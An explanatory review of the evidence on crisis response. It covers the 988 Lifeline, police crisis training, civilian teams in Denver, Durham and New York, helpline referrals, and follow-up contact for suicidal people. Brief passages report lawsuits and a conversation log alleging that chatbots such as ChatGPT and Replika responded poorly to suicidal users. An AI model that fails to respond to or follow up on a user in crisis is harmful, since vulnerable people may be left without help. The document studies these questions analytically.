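In December 2026 Lisa Zoroya sued the 988 Lifeline, Vibrant Emotional Health, a local crisis centre and the health system UPMC over the death of her husband, Anthony. WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026) reports her allegations but includes no reply from the defendants. Anthony Zoroya contacted the Lifeline on 30 December 2024 and first reached an automated system. He allegedly indicated in response to its prompts that he had access to the means by which he intended to die. The system then connected him to a crisis counsellor, but he stopped responding during their conversation. Lisa Zoroya alleges that nobody requested a welfare check or tried to contact him again. He was found dead the next day.

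If this is accurate, the Lifeline did most of what people want a chatbot to do by asking about danger and passing him to a trained person. The alleged failure came at the end, when he went silent. A chatbot also loses contact with its user at that point. A counsellor, unlike a chatbot, can then call back or request a visit, though a police visit can frighten someone who has only fallen asleep. The case suggests that handing someone to a human service is not enough if nobody there is responsible for what happens when the person stops answering. It doesn't show that a chatbot would have done as well as the Lifeline.

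### People who say a chatbot helped

People who get through a crisis with a chatbot's help have no reason to sue, so their accounts come from surveys and online comments, such as the testimonies Ajmani and colleagues collected and the comment on Techdirt.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, about their loneliness, social support and opinions of the chatbot. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. A leading question therefore can't explain these answers, and other students may have had similar experiences that they didn't mention.

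However, the survey had no comparison group and reached only people who were using Replika. Students upset by Replika may have deleted it, and anyone who had died could not answer. The paper's summary also makes the weaker claim that Replika halted suicidal thoughts, which often pass on their own. The answers don't show how today's Replika responds to a crisis, because the students used an earlier version. Replika has since done badly in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

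The 30 students and Laura Reiley all make claims about what would have happened without a chatbot. The students believe they would have attempted suicide, and Reiley believes her daughter might have lived. They are in a good position to describe what happened, but they can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so it would be inconsistent to accept one claim as proof and dismiss the other as anecdote.

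### How cases come to light

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show the order of events. Rottenberg's log shows that a chatbot can name the right service and still never ask why the user won't tell her therapist. Collecting more such cases won't show how often these failures happen. Chatbots are now so common that many people who die by suicide will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide risk.

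The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how common harm is, because a few organisations file many of them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days of October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who shared lawyers and reused long passages word for word. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed another four, and had filed a dozen earlier. A jump in the number of suits may therefore reflect how many cases these lawyers were ready to file that week.

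Lawyers also have reason to prefer cases in which the chatbot is the only obvious cause. When Tech Justice Law (2026) announced its October suits, it stressed that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation had found no family or emotional cause for his death. A case involving someone with a long history of depression would be harder to prove, although such people may be more likely to take a crisis to a chatbot. OpenAI has a fair point that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances, but defendants select their evidence too.

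Other cases never surface. The Raines found their son's conversations only because they searched his devices, and Rottenberg's came to light by chance. A family without the password, or with no reason to look, would have nothing to take to a lawyer or a reporter. The known cases could be a small fraction of the deaths in which a chatbot played a part, even though publicity makes them look numerous. The known cases also lag behind current chatbots. The Raine and Carrier suits both concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and according to NPR, most companies have tightened their safeguards in the past year.

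Researchers could get closer to a rate by starting from deaths instead of lawsuits. Coroners could request chatbot records for every suicide in a region, whether or not the family suspected a chatbot was involved, and researchers could compare these with the records of similar people who had been suicidal and survived. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because the people in greatest distress may also talk to chatbots most.

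## What happened when cities changed who answers crisis calls

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots fail people in crisis. Researchers who study emergency calls have better evidence, because cities often change who answers calls in some districts before others, and the districts that haven't changed yet serve as a comparison group.

The reforms differ in how much they reduce the role of the police. Some departments train their officers, while others send a clinician with them. A growing number of cities send civilians instead. In England, police forces now decline some calls even when nobody else is ready to take them. Training has had little measurable effect on arrests, but civilian teams seem to reduce them. Few studies followed people long enough to see whether they got better.

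### Training the officers who already come

Crisis Intervention Teams (CIT) leave the police in charge of the call and try to change how they handle it. Their core is a 40-hour course. Community organisations and relatives of people with mental illness teach officers about mental illness, the law and local services, according to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The programme also encourages departments to work with other agencies, so officers can take people to care instead of arresting them by default.

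Disability Scoop's *Crisis Training Pays Big Dividends, Study Finds* describes a study based on interviews with 586 officers, 251 of them CIT-trained, and a review of more than 1,000 encounters. The trained officers knew more about mental health and de-escalation, arrested fewer people and referred more of them to treatment. But the training may attract officers who were already more patient with people in crisis, so it's hard to tell from this comparison how much of the difference the training caused.

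Studies that pool the research find less benefit from crisis intervention training. *Do Crisis Intervention Teams Reduce Arrests and Improve Officer Safety?* (Taheri, 2016) combined earlier evaluations and found a small difference in arrests of 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.495). If the training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The result for officer safety was not significant either. This doesn't prove that the training fails, because the estimate is consistent with anything from a modest effect in one direction to a fairly large one in the other. The College of Policing's *Crisis intervention teams (CITs)*, a summary based on a meta-analysis of seven American studies, notes that individual evaluations found effects in both directions.

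The 2019 review *Effectiveness of Police Crisis Intervention Training Programs* also finds little peer-reviewed evidence that CIT reduces arrests, injuries or use of force, though it probably diverts some people from jail to psychiatric facilities. The Niskanen Center's *Research roundup* goes further and reports that researchers have consistently found no reduction in force. Thomas Dee, a Stanford researcher who has evaluated other crisis reforms, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that 40 hours of training may be too little to prepare an officer for so many kinds of need, and that officers who want to help but don't know how may overuse psychiatric detention. *Mental health and routine police work* concludes from 63 studies that police develop these skills mostly through experience, much like the officers Bittner followed in San Francisco.

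Some of the trouble on crisis calls comes from the arrival of the police itself, and training officers doesn't remove it. The New York City Comptroller's May 2025 *Audit of the Behavioral Health Emergency Assistance Response Division's Effectiveness* recounts the death of Deborah Danner, aged 66, in 2016. An emergency medical technician had reached her first and persuaded her to put down a pair of scissors and a baseball bat. When the police came in, she picked them up again, and an officer shot her dead. A better-trained officer might have waited outside and let the technician finish, but the technician had been managing without police help.

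### A clinician beside the officer

A co-responder programme keeps the officer and adds a mental health worker. Indianapolis has tested the idea twice, with different results. *Evaluation of a Police–Mental Health Co-response Team Relative to Traditional Police Response* (Bailey, Lowder and colleagues, 2021) compared 313 people who met a co-response team in 2017 with 315 who got the usual police response. The odds of an immediate arrest were about half as high with the team (odds ratio 0.48). The calls weren't randomly assigned, however, so the team's cases may have been easier in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

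Lowder, Grommon and colleagues (2024), in *Police-mental health co-response versus police-as-usual response to behavioral health emergencies*, then ran the first randomised trial of co-response. Between January 2020 and March 2021, they identified mental health calls by set phrases on the police radio and randomly told the team to go or hold back. The final analysis included 435 of the 686 randomised calls. Over the following 12 months, people who had met the team were no less likely to need an ambulance. Their odds were 1.26 times those of people who received the usual police response, with a plausible range from 0.85 to 1.88. The researchers also found no significant differences in jail bookings, emergency department visits or outpatient care.

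The trial covered one police district on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. during the first year of the pandemic, and it lost more than a third of its calls. The range of 0.85 to 1.88 is also wide enough to include a real benefit or a real harm. Still, its null result is better evidence on long-run effects than the earlier study. The two don't quite contradict each other, because a clinician may well prevent an arrest that night without changing what happens over the following year. Another trial, which randomised police shifts in a mostly suburban and rural county, also found no significant difference in how often people had later contact with the police.

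Results were more favourable in San Mateo County, California. Dee and Jaymes Pyne, also of Stanford, tracked 48 police areas from January 2019 to June 2023 and compared changes in the 26 that got co-responders with changes in the 22 that did not, according to the Gardner Center (2024), a Stanford research centre. Involuntary psychiatric holds, which allow a hospital to keep someone for up to 72 hours, fell by about 17% where co-responders worked, CalMatters (2025) reports. That was roughly 370 fewer holds over two years. Repeat mental health calls also became less likely. The drop in holds fits Dee's suspicion that officers on their own detain too many people. The number of holds doesn't show whether the people who stayed at home were safe there, though the drop in repeat calls is a good sign.

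### Civilians in place of the police

The first American programme to send civilians instead of police to crisis calls began in Eugene, Oregon, in 1989. Crisis Assistance Helping Out On The Streets (CAHOOTS) ran around the clock until April 2025, when funding problems ended its service in Eugene, according to *From Dispatch to Doorstep*, a report by New York City's Independent Budget Office (Stuart and Dolan, 2026). It still operates 12 hours a day in nearby Springfield. A county mobile crisis service that started in 2024 now meets some of the demand in Eugene.

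CAHOOTS became a model for other cities despite little evidence of what it achieved. Conversable Economist's *CAHOOTS in Denver* (2022) reports that, as of 2022, nobody had evaluated it rigorously and people disagreed about how to count the calls it had diverted from the police. The count is hard because civilian teams do some work that police would never have done, such as checking on a lonely man, which helps him but doesn't divert a call.

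Denver based its Support Team Assistance Response programme, STAR, on CAHOOTS, and the evaluation of STAR's pilot is the best known of any civilian team. Starting in June 2020, the pilot sent out a mental health clinician and a paramedic in a van, without police. It ran for six months in eight of the city's 36 police precincts, on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Operators at 911 could send the van to calls about matters such as intoxication, trespassing, suicidal people and welfare checks, as long as nobody had reported weapons, threats, violence or a serious medical problem. The team handled 748 incidents, about six per shift, and police officers requested it for about a third of them.

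Dee and Pyne (2022), in *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises*, compared the change in recorded crime in those eight precincts with the change over the same months in the other 28. Their model treats the logarithm of a precinct's monthly count of minor offences as the sum of a precinct effect, a month effect and the effect of STAR. They estimated this last effect at −0.41, which means that recorded minor offences fell by about 34% (e^(−0.41) ≈ 0.66). Offences unrelated to STAR's work, such as burglary, barely changed. The researchers found no such drop in the three previous years, so the season doesn't explain it.

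Part of this effect comes from record-keeping. Police officers, not STAR staff, record offences, so a man drinking in a doorway doesn't appear in the crime statistics if the van comes instead of a patrol car, even if he behaves as before. He still benefits, because he avoids an arrest or a citation. Dee and Pyne argue that actual offending fell as well. They estimate that STAR prevented 1,376 recorded offences (84.3 per precinct per month × 0.34 × 8 precincts × 6 months). At the usual 1.4 offences per incident, the van's 748 calls could account for at most 1,047 of these, which suggests that people also committed fewer offences. But the estimated 34% reduction has an uncertainty range of about 24% to 42%, so the true total could be from about 970 to 1,700. At the lower end, record-keeping could explain all of it.

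Minor offences also fell at hours when the van was off duty. Dee and Pyne suggest that people the team had helped may have stayed out of trouble afterwards. Another possibility is that policing changed. The pilot began a week after the murder of George Floyd, and if officers downtown became less inclined to book people for minor disorder that summer, minor offences would have fallen while burglary stayed the same. The researchers' checks account for the season and the pandemic better than for a change in policing, so it seems reasonable to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

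The pilot cost $208,141, or about $151 for each offence avoided, compared with about $646 in direct criminal justice costs for a typical minor offence. These figures exclude any costs to the health system from the team's referrals.

Durham, North Carolina, is a newer and broader test. Its Holistic Empathetic Assistance Response Team, HEART, sends social workers, emergency medical technicians and peer support specialists to nonviolent calls. Before the programme began, the city reviewed its 911 data and found that violent crime made up less than 2% of calls, according to Tradeoffs' *How Durham, North Carolina, Got Police Onboard with Unarmed Crisis Response* (2025). Ryan Smith, who runs the city department responsible for HEART, told Tradeoffs that most calls that didn't involve a fire, a medical emergency or a crime had gone to the police because the city had no other branch to send.

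Durham uses co-responders as well as civilian teams, so researchers could compare the two models in one city. Ba, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Response?*, found that HEART reduced crime reports, arrests and response times. The reductions came mainly from civilians who helped by phone or in person, and much less from teams that paired civilians with police. RTI's *Alternatives to Police Response*, a separate evaluation by a research institute, also found that sending an unarmed team made enforcement outcomes such as arrest less likely. ABC11's *Durham's HEART program shows major drop in crime reports since inception* reports larger drops in city data, with nearly 60% fewer crime reports and 56% fewer arrests. Those figures probably cover only the kinds of calls HEART takes, since 51 staff could hardly halve crime reports across an entire city.

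HEART also led to more 911 calls later on, which Ba and colleagues take as a sign that residents trust the service more. Lowder and colleagues worried that co-response in Indianapolis might encourage people to rely on emergency services. Call data can't be used to tell whether someone called again because the last visit went well or because nothing had changed. That would require information about callers' health, which neither study's main measures include.

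### How a 911 centre decides who goes

The reforms apply only to calls that 911 centre staff select for them. New York's Behavioral Health Emergency Assistance Response Division (B-HEARD), which has the best-documented process, has sent teams of two emergency medical technicians and a social worker to some mental health calls instead of police since 2021.

Suppose the sister whose brother has not slept for four days lives in the Bronx and calls 911 at nine in the evening. Under the procedure described in the Comptroller's audit, a police call-taker asks whether her brother has a history of emotional disturbance, whether he is acting rationally, whether he is depressed, suicidal, violent or armed, and whether he has taken drugs or alcohol. Because the problem is medical or psychiatric, the police call-taker brings in an ambulance call-taker from the fire department and stays on the line. The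 ambulance call-taker asks further questions from a computer program and gives the call a code.

The call's code determines who comes. If the brother has a weapon, is violent or is in immediate danger of suicide, he gets police officers and an ambulance. If nobody knows of a weapon or an immediate threat, he should get a B-HEARD team. The call stays with the police if no ambulance call-taker picks up or the sister hangs up before the questions are finished. The unofficial rule from the 1970s, "When in doubt, send a car out", therefore still applies to calls that nobody has had time to assess.

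Her brother would probably qualify for a B-HEARD team. But he wouldn't get one if she called between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m., when the program is closed, or lived on Staten Island, which is outside the 31 of 78 police precincts it covers. Even if she called from the Bronx at 9 p.m., he might not get one. According to the audit, the pilot areas received 96,291 mental health calls during operating hours in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Only 37,113 counted as eligible, and 24,071 of those got a team, which is a quarter of all calls received during those hours. Another 14,200 calls would have been eligible but came in overnight.

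The share has since fallen. Stuart and Dolan found that in the first three months of 2025, 7,614 calls came in, 3,154 were eligible, and a team reached the scene in 1,047, about one in seven of all calls. Over the life of the programme, the share of eligible calls that the city assigned to a team dropped from nearly 80% to 37%. Some of that drop may not be real, because until June 2024 teams also went to some calls that nobody had triaged, and in one early quarter the city assigned teams to more calls than it counted as eligible.

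City officials say that when eligible callers don't get a B-HEARD team, it is mostly because every team is busy. The auditors couldn't check this because the Mayor's Office of Community Mental Health, which oversees the programme, did not record the reasons. The explanation is still plausible, because B-HEARD grew from three precincts to 31 while its budget rose by 35%, and nine teams per shift cover the whole area. In early 2025, its teams typically spent 33 minutes on scene, compared with 19 minutes for other responders. Social workers are also hard to recruit, especially for a shift that ends at 1 a.m.

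The police and fire departments disagree on how often B-HEARD responds. In 2026 the police commissioner told the City Council that it had answered 1,411 of nearly 18,000 potentially eligible calls in the first four months of the year, or 8%. The fire department's figure was 2,020 of 2,058, or 98%, according to Gothamist's *B-HEARD responses have fallen, but city agencies disagree on the extent*. The police count includes calls from outside the programme's hours and precincts, which the fire department excludes. Both percentages can be accurate, but only the police figure gives some idea of how much crisis work still goes to officers. Counting fewer calls as eligible can raise a programme's response rate even if it helps no one new.

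Like New York, other places send civilian teams to only some eligible calls. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, sent its civilian CARE team directly to 294 of 624 eligible 911 calls between May 2024 and June 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *New Report Evaluating Orange County's Crisis Assistance, Response, & Engagement (CARE) Team*. HEART doesn't run overnight either, and it can't reach every eligible call during the day.

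Strict triage seems to keep the teams safe. The Government Performance Lab's *Strengthening Alternative 911 Emergency Response* reports that HEART's civilians called the police for backup on 0.02% of calls. Chapel Hill's team never abandoned a call for safety reasons. These records show that call-takers can identify calls that civilians can handle safely, but not that civilians could safely take the calls now sent to the police, which include many from the most dangerous moments of a crisis.

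### When the police step back

Right Care, Right Person, the English policy, lists calls that the police will no longer take, whereas American cities add a responder and then route calls to it. *Mental health and routine police work* describes three changes under the policy. Police divert some callers to mental health helplines and decline requests from health and social care agencies to check on somebody's welfare. They also decline to look for patients missing from healthcare facilities, unless there is a significant likelihood of serious harm.

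Evaluations found that the policy saves officers' time and that health and social care agencies have concerns about how police apply it. Neither finding shows whether people in crisis are better or worse off. The dispute is about who should respond when police decline a request. Police leaders can fairly point out that an officer is a poor choice for checking on a patient who has missed an appointment, but the King's Fund and the government's own evaluation both found that other services lacked the capacity to take over. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow the people whose requests the police declined and find out whether anyone else came.

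The type of call probably matters a great deal. A hospital that has lost track of a patient can send its own staff to look, much as the psychiatric hospital in Portland could have managed its own patients. A charity worker worried about a man who hasn't opened his door for three days may have nobody else to send. A policy that treats the two requests alike could push the hospital to search for its own patient but leave nobody to check on the man.

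The exception for serious harm also leaves the police with a difficult judgement. As in New York, a call-taker has to decide from a few minutes of conversation whether harm is likely. New York sends an officer when nobody can assess the call, but if an English call-taker wrongly judges the danger to be low, it is possible that nobody will come.

### What the reforms support together

Denver provides an indirect test of training on its own. Its officers already had CIT training, so Dee and Pyne were comparing civilians with trained police. The van greatly reduced the number of recorded offences, even allowing for the doubts about the size of the effect, so training alone had probably not been enough to keep people in crisis out of the criminal justice system. Training may still be worthwhile, since police will keep the calls that involve weapons and violence, but the evidence gives no reason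 to expect it to change much by itself.

It is harder to establish whether a new responder needs somewhere to take people, because none of these evaluations compares teams that have good services behind them with teams that don't. The best clue is in the Indianapolis trial, where people who met a clinician were no more likely to show up in outpatient care during the next year. Apparently the visit didn't connect them to lasting treatment, or none was available. Lowder and colleagues favour the second explanation and blame the lack of a working national mental health system. Alex Vitale, who advised New York's mayor on community safety, told Gothamist that B-HEARD's patients routinely end up in the emergency room, where the police used to take them.

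New York doesn't know whether its teams do better than that. In a survey of people who had accepted help from B-HEARD, 96% felt it had helped them, but only one in five of those eligible answered, and the auditors did not verify the results. The city doesn't track whether people get treatment after the visit. The Mayor's Office argues that such tracking is beyond the job of an emergency service, which should be judged on whether it assesses people and connects them to care. The auditors reply that connecting people to care is one of the programme's stated goals, and that nobody can know whether a connection worked without checking afterwards. The auditors have the better argument, because Bittner's officers also considered their job done when they left the scene, and the same people kept coming back to their attention.

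The order of the changes seems to matter too. Denver kept its police on call while it tried out STAR, so somebody still came if the van was busy. Officers also referred about a third of the van's calls. In England the police withdrew before other services had the staff to take over, and in Eugene the civilians left while a newer county service could meet only part of the demand. Neither of these two cases has a comparison group, so they show that gaps in service can open but not how many people went without help.

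Building the new service first costs more because a city has to pay for both responders for a while. Money is a bigger obstacle than lack of interest. Nearly 100 American cities now have unarmed 911 teams (Anderson, 2026, *How unarmed 911 teams are reshaping public safety in nearly 100 cities*), and Baltimore's council approved a civilian department for mental health and other nonviolent calls in November 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Baltimore approves mental crisis response agency after mother's call for change*). In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani campaigned on a $1.1 billion community safety agency that would take over much of this work, but the office that opened in 2026, which also handles violence prevention, received $260 million (Daniel, 2026, *Q&A*).

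## Whether referrals and crisis lines work

Cities can send a team to a person's door, but a chatbot can usually only give the person a crisis line number. The number helps only if the person uses it, somebody answers, and the conversation does some good. Researchers have run randomised trials of ways to get people to make contact, but most of what they know about the conversation itself comes from asking callers afterwards.

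### From a number on the screen to a conversation

Search engines were making cold referrals long before today's chatbots. Since 2010 they have gradually added a box with a helpline number that appears when someone searches for information about suicide. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They found that 38.6% of people who clicked on the notice searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't, a gap small enough to be chance. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Google showed notices at the time and Bing did not, but there was no significant difference in how often their users searched again.

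The researchers counted searches, not calls, so this doesn't show that the notices fail. The notice displays the number, and a call made straight after reading it would not appear in the data. The results do suggest that notices don't push people towards harmful pages. People who saw more pages discouraging suicide among their results were also somewhat more likely to search for help later, so the results shown around the number may matter. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a 2023 trial, similarly found that many people used an advert offering help even though a hotline box was probably on the same page.

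*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether an automated message could get more people to use the crisis services on a list. The trial ran on Koko, an app where anonymous users post about their troubles and other users reply. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups, and its software and moderators later flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. Everyone flagged saw the list. Koko also asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use it, and only 21.8% answered "very likely".

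The rest could use a menu to select what was putting them off, then read a few sentences about it. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%) and that they didn't want the police called (42.5%). Anyone who selected the concern about police read that crisis lines very rarely send emergency services to a caller.

Koko sent a follow-up question some hours later. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service, or one extra person for every 11 in the treatment group. But only 41.3% of the flagged users answered. If none of the others used a crisis service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. The results rely on users' own reports, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of asking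 people about their intentions.

At least 16% of the control group, who saw only a list of services, said they had used it within hours, whereas none of the 53 people who described their crises to Ajmani and colleagues had called a helpline. Part of the explanation may be that Koko's list included services that people could text, which somebody who is already typing may find easier than calling. Of the users who named a service, far more had contacted Crisis Text Line than a suicide hotline. However, every group saw a list, so some of these people might have sought help anyway.

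*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging Dutch trial. The trial recruited people who had scored high on the national helpline's online test for suicidal thoughts but were not already very likely to contact it. Half read a message tailored to their reason for holding back, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the general-advice group then clicked the link to the helpline, which is no real difference. The tailored group said they were slightly more likely to get in touch later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did.

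The trials differ in ways that could explain the results. The Dutch control group read a text that already encouraged people to make contact, while Koko's control group saw only a list. The Dutch trial also measured whether people clicked immediately, while Koko's users had several hours to act. A tailored message therefore seems to help modestly at best.

Making contact easy may help more than finding the right words. Both Dutch groups finished on a screen with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of participants chose the helpline. Normally, fewer than one in ten people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The study participants were volunteers, so they may have been more willing than most to seek help, but the gap is large.

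### What callers say afterwards

Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, has evaluated American crisis lines for about two decades. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 Lifeline centres in 2020 or 2021. More than half had attempted suicide before. They also summarise Gould's earlier evaluations:

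| Service and year of study | How researchers asked | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (2007) | Ratings at the start and end of the call, then weeks later | Less hopelessness and less intent to die by the end of the call; 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again |
| Follow-up calls from counsellors (2018) | Interviews | 80% said the follow-up stopped them from killing themselves |
| Lifeline online chat (2021) | Surveys before and after the chat | Two-thirds of suicidal users found it helpful; nearly half felt less suicidal |
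| Crisis Text Line (2022) | Surveys after the conversation | Nearly 90% found it helpful; nearly half of suicidal texters felt less suicidal |
| Phone calls (2025) | Interviews, on average 13 days later | 97.7% said the call helped; 88.1% said it stopped them from killing themselves; 40.8% had suicidal thoughts again |

The phone line looks better than the chat line, but callers spoke to an interviewer while chat users filled in an automated survey, and people tend to give interviewers more favorable answers.

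None of these results has a comparison group. People usually call at their worst moment, and many would feel better two weeks later whatever they did. The sample also leaves out the callers most likely to have had a bad experience. Counsellors invited people to take part only at the end of the call, which excluded anyone who hung up early, and they did not invite callers who needed emergency services. They approached 1,169 people to get the 437 interviews. The study's funding came through Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the Lifeline, and one of the researchers works there.

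The callers' answers are still some evidence. Someone who says a call stopped them from killing themselves could be wrong, like the students who credited Replika, but 69.6% said it had done so "a lot", and they had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating. Comparing callers is also informative, as those who felt the counsellor had listened and worked through the problem with them were less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards. This may be partly because people who recover remember the counsellor more fondly.

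*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed the research on crisis lines and concluded that high-quality evidence that they work was lacking. Better evidence is hard to get because researchers can't ethically leave half the calls unanswered for comparison. Crisis centres could at least record what happens to more callers. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026), the centres still lack meaningful data on what support callers received and how those callers fared.

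### Deaths since 988 opened

The switch to a three-digit number, 988, in July 2022 gave researchers another way to look for an effect. In the most widely reported study, a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, Patel, Liu and Jena used the trend in suicides among people aged 15 to 34 since 1999 to project how many would have died without 988. They projected 39,901 deaths between July 2022 and December 2024, but there were 35,529, or 11% fewer (AJMC, 2026). In the ten states where the number of answered calls rose most, deaths were 18.2% below the projection, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*.

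A projection like this counts the effects of everything else that changed for young Americans in those years as effects of 988. Experts told the Miami Herald that other changes around 2022 make the effect of 988 hard to isolate. HealthDay's *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* (2026) reports that young people in England saw no similar fall, which makes a worldwide cause less likely but doesn't rule out an American one. The comparison between states has a similar weakness, because states that answered many more calls may also have expanded other services. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that mobile crisis teams are handling 40% more cases than in 2022.

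*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing states that differed in how many of their own calls they answered before 988. Some left many calls for centres elsewhere to answer, while others answered nearly all of them. The new federal money should have made the most difference in the states with the largest gaps, and those states went on to answer many more calls. If answering more calls saves lives, suicides should have fallen more there than in other states. Hansen and colleagues found no such difference, and they consider their estimates precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

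The two results can both be right. Hansen and colleagues measured the effect of extra capacity, so they would miss any benefit that reached all states equally, such as a number that is easier to remember. A fall among the young would also be hard to see in the whole population, because the 4,372 fewer deaths in the JAMA letter equal only about 3.5% of all American suicides over those two and a half years. Still, the design Hansen and colleagues used is better at separating the effect of 988 from other causes, so it is reasonable to doubt that 988 caused most of the 11% fall. A call could also get someone through a night without lowering the national suicide rate, since many people who die by suicide never call.

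### Handing over and calling back

A person who reaches a counsellor may still need another handoff, to a mobile crisis team, a clinic or an ambulance. *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago report on how 911 and 988 work together, describes what a warm handoff involves besides staying on the line. The first helper tells the person about the transfer and asks for consent where possible, without taking silence for agreement. The helper then explains the situation to the next helper so that the person doesn't have to repeat it, sharing only what the next helper needs to know. If a team is on its way, the first helper stays until it arrives.

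This definition comes from discussions among people who work in 911 and 988 centres, not from a trial. Some evidence suggests that an ordinary referral adds little. About half of the callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed had been referred to mental health services during the call, and they did no better on any outcome than the others. Counsellors may have referred the people with the worst problems, which would hide a benefit. Callers who had made a plan with the counsellor for any future crisis were more likely to say that the call had done "a lot" to stop them from killing themselves (73.4% against 57.1%).

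Stanley and colleagues (2018) tested safety plans combined with follow-up phone calls in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. A safety plan is a short list, written by the patient with a clinician, of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact, and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer. Staff at five emergency departments for US veterans wrote plans with suicidal patients and phoned them at least twice after they went home, while four other departments gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second showed suicidal behaviour. Patients in the first group also had about twice the odds of attending outpatient mental health care.

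The researchers compared hospitals without randomising patients, so differences between the hospitals could explain some of this. They also can't separate the benefit of the plan from that of the phone calls. But they measured recorded behaviour rather than patients' opinions, which makes this stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey.

An older trial suggests that contact can help even when it offers no treatment. Motto and Bostrom (2001), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, studied 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or a suicidal crisis and had then refused or dropped out of further care. Half received short letters several times a year for five years that expressed concern and asked for nothing. Clinicians now call such messages caring contacts. The people who got letters had a significantly lower suicide rate during the first two years,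 after which the difference faded. Like the people in the trial, many who confide in chatbots have turned down services.

A one-off visit seems to do less than repeated contact, since the clinicians' visits in Indianapolis didn't lead more people into outpatient care. The veterans' hospitals and the letter writers contacted people again, which they could do because they had a phone number or an address and someone assigned to follow up.

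### Sending help to someone who refuses it

Under Vibrant's guidance, counsellors should transfer a call to 911 without the caller's consent if the caller is at imminent risk and hasn't been able to make a plan for staying safe. A practitioner told Scaffidi and colleagues that this often happens because the caller has hung up or stopped responding before the counsellor could ask what help they would accept.

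The definition of imminent risk matters a great deal. The National Emergency Number Association, which sets standards for 911, looks for intent to die, a plan and the ability to carry it out, all close in time to the possible act. The Lifeline's definition covers a person whose current state is believed to indicate actions that "could lead to" suicide. Read literally, that could include almost any suicidal caller, so the decision depends heavily on the counsellor's judgement. In chatbot tests, clinicians reading the same conversation often disagreed about whether the risk was high or imminent.

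Koko told its users in 2017 that such rescues happen in fewer than 1% of cases, and Scientific American cites a 2024 white paper that also calls them rare. Neither source gives a current count. Even at 1%, 8 million contacts a year would lead to 80,000 rescues. The rate must also be higher among suicidal callers than among all contacts, because many people contact 988 about other kinds of distress.

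The argument for the policy is that a suicidal crisis can pass, and someone who is kept alive may later be glad of it. Not sending a visit also carries a risk. In the suit over Anthony Zoroya's death, his widow alleges that nobody requested a visit after he stopped answering. But there is little evidence about how people fare after a forced visit. Gould's 2025 interviews left out callers who needed emergency services, the people who could say whether the visit saved them. An earlier study by Gould found that when callers judged to be at imminent risk were more engaged in the conversation, counsellors were better able to reduce the danger without calling emergency services.

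Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) argues that hotlines presented as safe and confidential lead to police encounters and psychiatric hospitalization, and that callers often don't know this can happen. Trans Lifeline is a hotline run by and for transgender people, and it does not send emergency services without a caller's consent. A police visit may make the crisis worse for someone whom police have hurt before. Supporters of this argument fear outcomes like the police killing of Deborah Danner in New York.

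The policy may also keep people from calling at all. Among reluctant Koko users, 42.5% didn't want the police called, and about 40% of suicidal callers in an earlier study by Gould named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. The reasons people give may not be the ones that determine what they do. Koko's users could choose several reasons, and "I just want to chat" was more common than not wanting the police called. Reading about a particular worry didn't make users more likely to contact a service. The evidence supports the claim that fear of police deters some people, but nobody yet knows how many would call if the policy changed.

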